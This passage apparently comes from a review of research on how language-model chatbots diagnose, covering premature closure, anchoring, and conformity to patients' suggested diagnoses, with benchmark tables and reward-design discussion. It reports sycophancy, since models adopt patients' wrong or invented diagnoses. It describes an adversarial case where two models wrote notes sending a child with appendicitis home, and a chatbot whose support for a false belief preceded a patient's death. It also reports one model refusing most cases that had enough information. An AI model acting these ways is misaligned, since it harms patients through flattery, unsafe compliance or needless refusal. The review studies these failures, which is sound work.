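| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B (medical) | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

GPT-5-mini evidently had enough medical knowledge to get about 95% of these cases right. Its first answers were much less accurate because it gave many of them before it had the relevant facts.

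Fang, Chen and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, but models differed widely. In cases with nine turns, Med42-v2-70B gave its first answer at turn 1.0 on average, almost always after seeing only the question and the options. GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to wait for more evidence before answering, but in 21.7% of the MedQA cases it never answered, even after the last piece. Its final accuracy of 93.2% must exclude those cases, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. Counting them as failures would lower it to about 73%. When the question came last, the model failed to answer only 2% of the time.

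Models often corrected their early mistakes. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, raising its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.8%. Other commercial models showed the same pattern. The smallest general model, Qwen2.5-3B, became less accurate between its first and final answers, with 16.0% changing from right to wrong and 9.6% from wrong to right.

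An early answer is therefore not always premature closure. If a model answers "migraine" at the second message and "brain haemorrhage" at the fifth, migraine served as a working diagnosis, which a doctor might also use. But MINT supplies the remaining facts whatever the model has answered, whereas a real user who reads "migraine" may close the app, take a painkiller and never see the correction.

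The researchers also found that laboratory results led models to answer early. They took the 249 MedQA cases that included such results, spread each over ten turns and moved the results to turn 2, turn 5 or turn 10. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it saw the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, compared with 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. Part of this fall is expected, because GPT-5-mini usually answers by about turn 4 and so would often have answered before the later results arrived. But the results also led to answers at turn 2 in 45.5% of cases in fields such as dermatology and neurology, where diagnosis depends less on them.

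GPT-5-mini's first answer was right about equally often whether the laboratory results came early (76.8%), in the middle (77.6%) or late (77.1%). Fang, Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that saving such evidence for later prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That figure matches the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%), with late laboratory results in both cases. The gap seems to come from when the model saw the question, and the case for holding back laboratory results is weak.

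MINT is also easier than a conversation in some ways. The model always receives the next fact, so it loses nothing by waiting and never has to choose what to ask. The options include the right diagnosis, so the model does not have to generate it. The model can choose only one option, so if it rates migraine most likely but haemorrhage quite possible, it cannot report the haemorrhage. The researchers describe hiding the question until the end as an analytic control, not a realistic way to use a chatbot, because patients usually begin with the question.

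### Newer models and a clinician on the same transcripts

More recent models seem to lose less by committing early. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol on transcripts of 60 simulated emergency call-outs. After every two utterances, the model had to either defer or choose one of 35 diagnoses.

| Who diagnosed | First diagnosis right | Diagnosis right on the full transcript |
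|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| One emergency clinician | 68.3% | 90.0% |

Claude Opus 5 was no more accurate after reading the rest of the transcript than when it first gave a diagnosis. Either it had already waited long enough, or it made poor use of the later evidence. The clinician's results suggest that this evidence was useful. The clinician committed after an average of only 19% of the dialogue and was wrong more often than either model at that point, but ended up more accurate than both. With a single clinician, the comparison is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that models commit to a diagnosis earlier than people do.

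Committing early does more harm in harder cases. On 69 interviews from history-taking exams, Claude Opus 5's first diagnosis was right 53.6% of the time and GPT-6 Sol's 48.8%. But both models gained only two or three points from the complete interview, so answering early explains little of their poor performance on these interviews. Ge and colleagues also note that their task allows only one correct diagnosis per dialogue and doesn't allow a differential.

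### Asking for the right evidence

These tests provide the facts, but a chatbot talking to a patient has to ask for them, and it can ask many questions without learning much.

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) gives two example dialogues that begin with the same complaint, a headache that has lasted about three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can lead to permanent blindness if untreated. In the first dialogue, the examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision, and reaches the right diagnosis. In the second, the examiner immediately suspects migraine or tension headache, asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses tension headache.

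The second examiner covers more topics than the first, but the answers do little to separate the possible diagnoses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a 90% chance of tension headache and a 10% chance of giant cell arteritis, and that jaw pain on chewing occurs in 40% of patients with arteritis and 1% of those with tension headache. If the patient reports jaw pain, the probability of arteritis rises to 82%, and if not, it falls to 6%. If stress is equally common in both conditions, asking about it leaves the probability of arteritis at 10% whatever the patient answers.

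The dialogues are illustrations, and Chouayfati and colleagues leave testing models to future work, but they propose ways to detect errors automatically from a transcript. An examiner shows anchoring if every question relates to a single wrong diagnosis, and premature closure if it gives a diagnosis before asking about enough of the symptoms that the diagnosis requires. Al Essa and colleagues objected that research on doctors infers premature closure from wrong answers instead of measuring it, and checking transcripts this way would partly meet that objection.

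*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases that a specialist wrote for the study. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment planning. At each turn, the model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

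Models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in the third round and never saw the genetic and molecular results that determine treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models that gathered more information were more accurate (correlation of 0.69), though stronger models may be better at both gathering and interpreting it.

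Early errors tended to last. In 323 runs the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of these (66%) it was still not fully right in the third round. The standard also rose between rounds, so this may not all be anchoring. A model that correctly said "acute myeloid leukaemia" could lose credit later for not giving the exact subtype, and about half of the initially correct diagnoses were marked down for this reason. Some models recovered much better than others. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

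The differential was the weakest part of the answer for all 32 models, averaging 43.6% compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis. This supports a similar finding by Rao and colleagues, because Braitsch and colleagues gave partial credit and allowed some extra conditions before deducting points. They caution that differentials are also the most subjective part to grade. They attribute the failures mainly to premature closure, anchoring and stopping the search too soon, but this explanation is less well supported. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 1,008 records of models' reasoning for such mistakes and found errors of any kind in only 89. No doctors worked through the cases for comparison.

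Models can also pursue one hypothesis and still produce too long a list. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions, using up to 20 questions. GPT-5.6 tended to keep asking about the diagnosis that the opening findings suggested. In a group of respiratory cases, it asked more questions than a simple decision tree but got less information from them. Further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses. When the patient had only one condition, models often found it but also listed others. A chatbot that lists five conditions may therefore have seriously investigated only one.

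Simply telling a model to ask more questions is therefore a poor remedy. In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) lengthened interviews by older models, such as GPT-4.1, from five questions to nine. The models collected more relevant history, but the diagnoses based on it did not become more accurate. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that accuracy barely improves beyond a short interview, because most of the extra questions yield little. According to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), an earlier benchmark, MediQ, even found that prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

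### Answering questions that lack the necessary facts

A model can also commit too early in a single reply, if the answer depends on something the user has not mentioned. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, studied this in five models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. They use "premature closure" more broadly than most writers on diagnosis do, to include giving advice when it would be safer to ask a question, decline or send the person for care.

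The first test mixed 250 MedQA questions that had the right option removed with 250 intact ones. The models could abstain if no option was appropriate, but they still chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. The results were almost the same on AfriMed-QA, a collection of questions from African medical schools.

This test differs greatly from a consultation. Patients do not give their doctor a set of wrong diagnoses and ask for the best one, and a model that picks the closest option may be treating the question as badly written. The result is still relevant to differentials in one way, because a doctor whose list omits the right disease has to notice that nothing on it fits, and these models were bad at detecting that.

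The second test is closer to what users do. It draws on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with scoring criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Handler and colleagues used 861 of these conversations, including 181 vague questions with no sign of danger and 180 vague questions that might be urgent. A reply to a vague low-risk question counted as premature closure if the model answered without asking for more information. A reply to a vague, possibly urgent question counted as premature closure if the model gave advice without suitably directing the person to care.

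Premature closure rates were 73% to 96% for the low-risk questions and 5% to 36% for the urgent ones. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on the low-risk questions, but these questions still accounted for about three-quarters of all its failures on HealthBench while making up only about a fifth of the questions.

One reason may be that missing facts are hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have several possible meanings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack facts needed for the answer. The question "Why do my hands shake?" is clear but gives no sign that the person forgot to mention a medicine, whereas a mention of chest pain is itself a warning.

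The two rates also measure different things. A model can pass an urgent question by telling the person to get help, even if it doesn't identify what information is missing, but it can pass a low-risk question only by asking for that information. Some of the low-risk "failures" may have been sensible general answers. The researchers had also instructed the models to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage questions.

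### What a safety prompt gains and costs

Handler and colleagues then added a safety instruction. On the multiple-choice questions, it told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. On the open questions, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty instead of speculating if it lacked the information for safe, specific advice. Rates of premature closure fell for every model:

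| Model | MedQA, right option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% to 42% | 21% to 16% | 74% to 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% to 65% | 25% to 19% | 59% to 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% to 29% | 24% to 16% | 90% to 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% to 48% | 34% to 28% | 77% to 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% to 53% | 45% to 38% | 91% to 82% |

The adversarial requests are 191 messages in which physicians tried to push a model into an unsafe answer. A user who offers their own theory can put related pressure on the model.

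The instruction's drawbacks were mostly small. Grok 3, which improved the most on the altered MedQA questions, became noticeably less accurate on the intact ones, while the other four models lost one percentage point on average. On HealthBench questions that already contained enough information, the models asked for more or referred the person elsewhere 3.5% of the time, both with and without the instruction.

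The modest gains on HealthBench are not surprising, since the instruction did not tell models to ask questions, and replies to the vague, low-risk cases failed if they didn't ask any. By contrast, a prompt in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) tells the model to identify missing information that could change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible. All four models that the developers tried it on scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, even after adjusting for reply length.

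Caution had greater drawbacks in psychiatry. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, from which section onwards. Even when allowed to abstain, most of the nine models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient, though only 9% of the notes were insufficient, so this rate is based on fewer than a hundred cases. Mistral-3.1-24B did better on those cases but refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that did contain enough information. When the researchers revealed the notes section by section, a prompt to clarify or abstain made premature diagnoses less common and missed diagnoses more common.

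Both studies used language models as judges. Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were also among the models tested, and based their main results on GPT-5.4's judgments. The two judges agreed fairly well, but GPT-5.4's first place on HealthBench would be more convincing if a different judge had scored the answers.

### When the list itself comes too soon

In one HealthBench case, a person reported recurrent hand tremors without giving a clear cause or context. Without the safety instruction, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. With the instruction, it briefly acknowledged some possible causes, focused on seeing a healthcare provider, and explained when to seek emergency care. The detailed reply scored 0.08 against the physicians' criteria, and the shorter one scored 0.75.

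A single case cannot show that the list lost the points, since the emergency advice may account for many of them. But it does show that naming several conditions does not always prevent premature closure. The list was long because the model had so little information about the patient. Anxiety, too much coffee, an overactive thyroid, a medicine and Parkinson's disease can all make hands shake. Without being told the person's age, their medicines or whether the shaking happens at rest, a model can rank these causes only by how common they are, so it gives the reader a lot of information but almost none about their own case.

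A model can also give dangerous advice alongside a correct list of diagnoses. One adversarial request described a five-year-old with fever and the classic signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan even though the child needed a surgeon. They did so with and without the safety instruction, and sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

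### Choosing between listing, asking and escalating

A reasonable rule for choosing a response uses the action threshold, the probability above which acting does more good than harm. If a dangerous condition is already probable enough to justify urgent care, the model should recommend that care. If not, it should ask for any fact the user could supply that would change what they ought to do. Once no such fact remains, a list of possible conditions is appropriate.

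| What the user has said | Best first step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The headache peaked within a minute | Escalate | A haemorrhage is likely enough to need urgent care |
| The headache is bad, with no word on how it began | Ask how fast it came on | The answer decides whether urgent care is needed |
| The headache built up slowly and resembles earlier migraines | List the likely causes and the warning signs | Further answers are unlikely to change the next step |
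| The hands have shaken for weeks, and the user has answered the obvious questions | List briefly and recommend an examination | The remaining causes need an examination or tests to tell apart |

The headache example from the first section shows how much one good question can help. Among 1,000 patients with a 5% chance of haemorrhage, scanning everyone brought no net benefit. If the doctor instead asks about onset and scans only those whose pain peaked within a minute, the earlier figures give 100 scans and 40 haemorrhages. Those 40 patients gain 40 × 19 = 760 units, the other 60 lose 1 unit each, and the net benefit is 700 units.

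This is also why a few well-chosen questions are better than a long interview. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that asks about the missing fact that best separates the remaining hypotheses, removes those that no longer fit, and stops when no informative question is left. For safety, such a system would ideally also consider how dangerous each condition is, so that it asks a question that could reveal a haemorrhage before one that separates two harmless kinds of headache.

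Some users never reply to a follow-up question, which the calculation doesn't account for. If a chatbot only asks "How quickly did it come on?", those users get no guidance. It can instead ask about the onset and explain what to do in the same message: "If the pain reached its worst within a minute, get emergency care now. If it built up more slowly, tell me whether you have had headaches like this before." This follows the KMed-31B prompt's approach of giving guidance under stated assumptions, and it directs people who need emergency care to get it without alarming everyone else as much.

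A chatbot should not wait for a complete differential before sending someone for urgent care. In the invented example, a patient whose headache peaked within a minute still has a 60% chance of something other than a haemorrhage, but working out what it is can wait until after the scan. Of the 900 patients with a slower onset, 10 have a haemorrhage. The risk in this group is below the threshold for a scan, so the list these patients receive should also tell them which changes would mean they need to go to hospital.

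## How a suggested diagnosis steers the answer

Users often suggest a diagnosis to a chatbot, sometimes just by asking "Is this a migraine?" If the model then settles on the wrong condition, researchers tend to call the error anchoring, but it could have at least three causes.

### Three effects that share a name

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates anchoring with an invented case. A patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing (ECG) shows complete heart block, an electrical fault that can itself cause a collapse. The model's answer is "seizure".

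Suppose the history makes a seizure 80% likely and a heart problem 20% likely. Suppose also that complete heart block shows up in 1% of people who have just had a seizure and 40% of people whose heart made them collapse. Multiplying each condition's probability by its rate of heart block gives 0.008 for a seizure and 0.080 for a heart problem, so once the ECG shows complete heart block, the probability of a seizure is only 9%. Seizure was a sensible first guess, but the model should have dropped it after the ECG.

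| Effect | How it could produce the answer "seizure" | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The epilepsy counts for too much because it came first | Give the same facts in a different order |
| Confirmation bias | The model asks about jerking and tongue-biting and never asks for an ECG | Let the model choose its questions, and check whether any answer could have counted against its first idea |
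| Conformity | The patient says "I had another seizure" and the model agrees | Keep the facts fixed and change only what the patient believes |

Changing the order of the information in a case is a fair test because the answer should stay the same. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the likelihoods in any order gives the same product.

Conformity, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy, is harder to isolate because a patient's belief can be evidence. For example, someone who has had ten seizures may well recognise another. The cleanest test uses a disease that doesn't exist, because a patient's belief that they have it is not evidence about the cause of their symptoms.

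Researchers do not use the labels "anchoring" and "confirmation bias" consistently. Martínez and Martínez would call the effect that Chouayfati and colleagues describe as anchoring confirmation bias, because it concerns which questions the examiner asks. They also criticise a Spanish experiment in which a patient's suggestion swayed doctors. The researchers had not recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand, so nobody can tell whether the suggestion shifted an existing opinion or gave the doctors a hypothesis to confirm. Martínez and Martínez propose comparing a named disease with a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and having some doctors write down their hypotheses before the cue and others after it.

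### Medical students and a misleading clue

Al Essa and colleagues varied the order of the facts in an experiment with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 written cases, some of which had a misleading feature at the start or end that suggested another disease. In one case, the patient had cirrhosis of the liver but had also had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, and some students diagnosed a recurrence of the cancer.

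| Misleading feature | Accuracy | Gave the misleading diagnosis | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 27% | 13% | 0.490 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.463 |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.436 |

The misleading feature clearly did harm, but it is less clear that its position mattered, because the difference between 17% and 11% was not statistically significant. Students read significantly faster when the feature came first than when it was absent, finishing a 150-word case about eight seconds sooner. They would presumably have slowed down if they had been weighing two competing diagnoses.

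Al Essa and colleagues regard the faster reading as a direct measurement of premature closure. They concede that confirmation bias could produce the same result, because students might have skimmed the rest of the case for evidence that supported the suggested diagnosis. The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect by asking students to work as quickly as possible and adding that "the first impression is often correct".

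Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, offers a simpler explanation. The researchers knew the feature was misleading, but to the students it was one more piece of evidence. A program that applied Bayes' theorem perfectly would also raise the probability of recurrent cancer when given the fact of the earlier cancer. It would raise it by the same amount whether the fact came early or late, which is compatible with the accuracy results.

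Norman's account does not explain why the students read faster. It also does not fully justify their answers, since a rational reader would raise the probability of cancer and then lower it again on reaching the signs of liver disease. That requires knowing what those signs mean, and these students diagnosed only about a quarter of the cases correctly even without a misleading feature. Al Essa and colleagues suspect that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible, and report that the effect disappears in doctors who know how to tell the competing diseases apart.

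### Do models give too much weight to what comes first?

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on emergency triage, in which a nurse rates how urgently a patient needs care. The models read 425 simulated conversations between nurses and patients. Deleting the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, changed how well the models' ratings agreed with the correct ones, while deleting later turns made almost no difference.

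One of the experiments is evidence against calling this anchoring, as the title does. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end of the conversation, every model's final performance returned to its usual level. If the complaint had counted for too much because it came first, it should have lost influence when it came last. The models seem to have relied heavily on the complaint wherever it appeared. Shuffling all the turns did change the ratings, so order may still matter, although a shuffled conversation is also harder to follow.

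In either case, the models made poor use of everything else. Three clinicians who read 50 of the conversations scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, while the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians also tended to wait longer before deciding.

Kesmen and colleagues provide better evidence that the opening matters. They gave each simulated patient two equally serious diseases and ran each consultation twice, opening once with the findings of each disease. GPT-5.6 found the disease that opened the consultation about twice as often as the other one. But the model chose its own questions, so it may have given the opening too much weight, looked only for evidence that fitted it, or both. In a related experiment, the opening included symptoms that both diseases cause, and GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of cases instead of 37%. The model apparently needed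 a finding that pointed to the second disease before it would consider it.

The blood cancer cases in Braitsch and colleagues' paper have the same ambiguity. In one, a model attributed the illness to an infection in all three rounds and never identified the relapse of the patient's bone marrow disease. The reviewer called this anchoring, but a model that looks only for signs of infection would make the same mistake.

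Anchoring seems rare when a model gets all the facts at once and nobody suggests an answer. Diyasena and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 193 questions from a British exam for doctors, three times in each of two modes. It made 46 errors in 1,158 answers. Two reviewers classified one of these errors as anchoring, five as confirmation bias and three as premature closure. GPT-5.2 did not give the answer in the epilepsy case, which was an illustration for the reviewers.

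### Patients who arrive with the wrong diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), GPT-4o mini played the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases. In one version, the patient described everything even-handedly. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers was right, stressed the findings that fitted it and played down the others without leaving them out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four options.

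| Model | Even-handed patient | Biased patient | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

The last column shows the study's first measure, the bias-induced accuracy decline. The second measure, the bias-influenced error proportion, is the share of wrong answers in biased consultations that match the patient's belief. It ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 1,000 consultations with biased patients, GPT-3.5 Turbo would give 750 wrong answers, and about 608 of them would match the patient's belief.

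Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with one third, since each question has three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they had the patient suggest the most plausible wrong option, which would probably attract more than a third of errors even if the patient never mentioned it. A better baseline would be how often the models chose the same option with the even-handed patient. The 81% is too high for the option's plausibility alone to explain, but the 46.7% may reflect little conformity to the patient's suggestion.

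The experiment also combines all three effects. The patient states the belief at the start, slants the evidence towards it and keeps proposing it, so the losses cannot be attributed to any one effect. The researchers acknowledge that real patients are usually less single-minded. The study appeared in June 2026, but all six models are 2024 versions, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how current chatbots would perform.

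### Switching to right and wrong suggestions

Resisting wrong suggestions is useful only if the model can still accept right ones. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 17 models.

Researchers turned multiple-choice questions into a series of suggestions. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer, for example between brain haemorrhage and migraine. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong answer, such as tension headache, and asks the model to keep its answer or switch. This continues until the model switches or the wrong answers run out.

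Conviction is the share of questions on which the model holds the correct position at every turn. As with answering too early, a small risk at each turn adds up over several turns. On MedQA, average accuracy across the 17 models fell from 57.4% when they saw all the options at once to 41.0% when the options came one by one. GPT-5.2 barely changed (90.5% to 89.8%), while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 73.6% to 56.3%.

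Models were worse at sticking with "none of the above". When Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, GPT-5.2 rejected every wrong suggestion on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and 49.0% of a set of difficult published cases. The paper also reports large drops from baseline, but these may be unreliable because its baseline figures for abstention are identical to those for accuracy.

Flexibility is a model's ability to give up "none of the above" once the right answer appears. Guo and colleagues compare how often a model accepts a right suggestion with how often it accepts a wrong one. The ratio of these two rates is a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly the model's agreement supports a suggestion. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a quarter of users' suggestions are right.

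| Model, on MedQA | Accepts a right suggestion | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Ratio | Chance that an accepted suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1% | 4.2% | 22 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 15.4% | 6.0 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8% | 38.5% | 2.4 | 44% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.7% | 49.2% | 1.0 | 24% |

When Qwen 3 32B agrees with a user's suggested diagnosis, its agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis is correct. GPT-5.2's agreement is strong evidence on these questions but weaker on the difficult published cases, where it accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions.

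Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for accepting right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and write that most models tend towards it. Their figures support this claim mainly for three Qwen 3 models and a couple of very small ones. On average, the 17 models were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones on MedQA, but they did accept more of the right ones (65.7%) than the wrong ones (36.3%).

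The Qwen 3 results may not show conformity. The three models kept the right answer through every turn on about 6% of MedQA questions and 13% of questions in the other two sets. Tossing a coin at each turn would give 6.25% over four turns and 12.5% over three. A model that conformed to the user's suggestions would switch far more than half the time, so these models may instead have handled the "stick or switch" question badly.

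### What current models do when a patient insists

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026) is the most informative test of newer models. It gave nine models 1,391 cases and asked for a ranked list of five diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. Because only the patient's stated belief varied, this test isolates conformity much better than the simulation by Zuo and colleagues.

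Across all nine models, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The two newest commercial models were less easily swayed. When the patient proposed a wrong disease similar to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient proposed a made-up disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for the older Gemma 3 27B.

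But the models often changed their diagnosis without adopting the patient's. When the patient suggested the similar disease, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%, mostly to a third condition. Each model's accuracy on MedQA fell by about 12 points. Counting only errors that match the patient's belief would miss most of this effect.

In one control condition, the patient expressed mild disagreement without naming a disease, and the models still changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. The rest of the list changed too. On a scale from 0 for an identical list to 1 for a completely different one, Claude Sonnet 5's list changed by 0.16 after neutral follow-up questions and by 0.67 after disagreement. A user who says "I'm not sure about that" may therefore get a substantially different list of possible conditions,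 even though their illness hasn't changed.

The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. The models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues connect this with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot supported his false belief that he had a rare complication. Riley refused treatment, even after two researchers whose study the chatbot had cited contradicted it. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

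These tests were limited because the researchers turned off the models' thinking modes and the simulated patients used more medical language than most people would. Some changes in diagnosis may also have been improvements, because the first diagnosis was usually wrong on the harder cases.

*When conviction outpaces evidence*, a study of people who suspect they have ADHD, varied how certain users were and how much clinical evidence they gave. When users were more certain but gave no more evidence, three models more often went beyond what the evidence supported. When users gave more clinical evidence instead, the answers generally moved in the right direction.

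### Why the remedies differ

A model can err by still answering "seizure" after seeing the heart block, or by correctly identifying the heart block and then switching to "seizure" because the patient insists. Telling a model to reconsider more readily may help with the first mistake but encourage the second, and telling it to stand firm may do the reverse. In the extreme case, a model that never changed its answer would have perfect conviction and no flexibility.

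For anchoring, Martínez and Martínez suggest considering several hypotheses at the start or delaying the decision. For confirmation bias, they recommend deliberately looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. To avoid conformity, a model should change its ranking only if it has a new finding or has discovered a mistake in its reasoning. The patient's disagreement can prompt it to check, but should not count as a finding.

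General warnings about bias are less promising. Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts on six models in the biased consultations. Asking the models to consider all relevant medical aspects improved every model by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias had mixed effects, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.8, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four worse. Norman notes there is also little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces their diagnostic errors.

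Zuo and colleagues also had a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had conducted the interview, this raised accuracy with biased patients from 25.0% to 63.7%. Accuracy with even-handed patients also rose, so part of the gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of patient shrank from 39 points to 15. When GPT-4o had conducted the interview, the gap grew from 8.5 points to 12.4. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation itself, its accuracy was only about 2 points lower with biased patients.

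The second model probably inherited some of the bias because it read the whole conversation, including the patient's theory and the first model's replies to it. Giving it only the symptoms and test results might work better, though Zuo and colleagues did not test this.

Chatbots should still consider users' suggestions, because they are sometimes right. A suggestion can add a condition the chatbot had left off its list, and the chatbot should then rank it based on the evidence. If the patient with epilepsy says "I had another seizure", the chatbot can keep seizure on the list while explaining that the ECG makes a heart problem much more likely and that a heart problem needs urgent treatment.

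## Why training favours one answer, and training for several

Chatbots can list possible conditions when asked to, but in several of the tests above they settled on a single diagnosis. This may be partly because of how developers train them.

### How a right-or-wrong reward narrows a model's answers

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, an answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

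Suppose a model is trained on thousands of patients like the invented one whose headache peaked within a minute, each with a 40% chance of brain haemorrhage, 35% of migraine and 25% of another benign cause. The answer key gives each patient's true condition. A model that named each condition as often as it occurs would be right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. A model that always said "haemorrhage" would be right 40% of the time. The training therefore pushes the model towards always saying "haemorrhage" and gives it no credit for also considering migraine, which is almost as likely.

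Asking the trained model repeatedly recovers few of the alternatives. If it outputs "haemorrhage" 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the chance that migraine appears at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, drew 30 answers per case from a model trained to give one diagnosis, and got only about four different diagnoses on average.

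The training algorithm can make this worse. Common methods score each answer relative to the others in its group. Li, Xu and colleagues argue in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* that this can magnify a few early successes and reduce what the model learns from other valid answers.

Medical training data also favour a single answer. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers train medical reasoning models mainly on multiple-choice questions with one best answer.

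### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri and colleagues changed what the reward pays for. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of artificial patients. Each patient comes with a list of plausible diagnoses, which serves as the answer key. The researchers compared three kinds of reward:

1. For a single answer, the reward is 1 if the diagnosis is on the accepted list and 0 if not.
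2. For a set, the model has to give exactly K different diagnoses after reasoning about them together. The reward is the number that are on the accepted list. If the model repeats a diagnosis, the whole response earns 0. In the main experiments, K was 3.
3. For a set with confidences, the model also attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each diagnosis, and the reward includes a penalty for inaccurate confidences:

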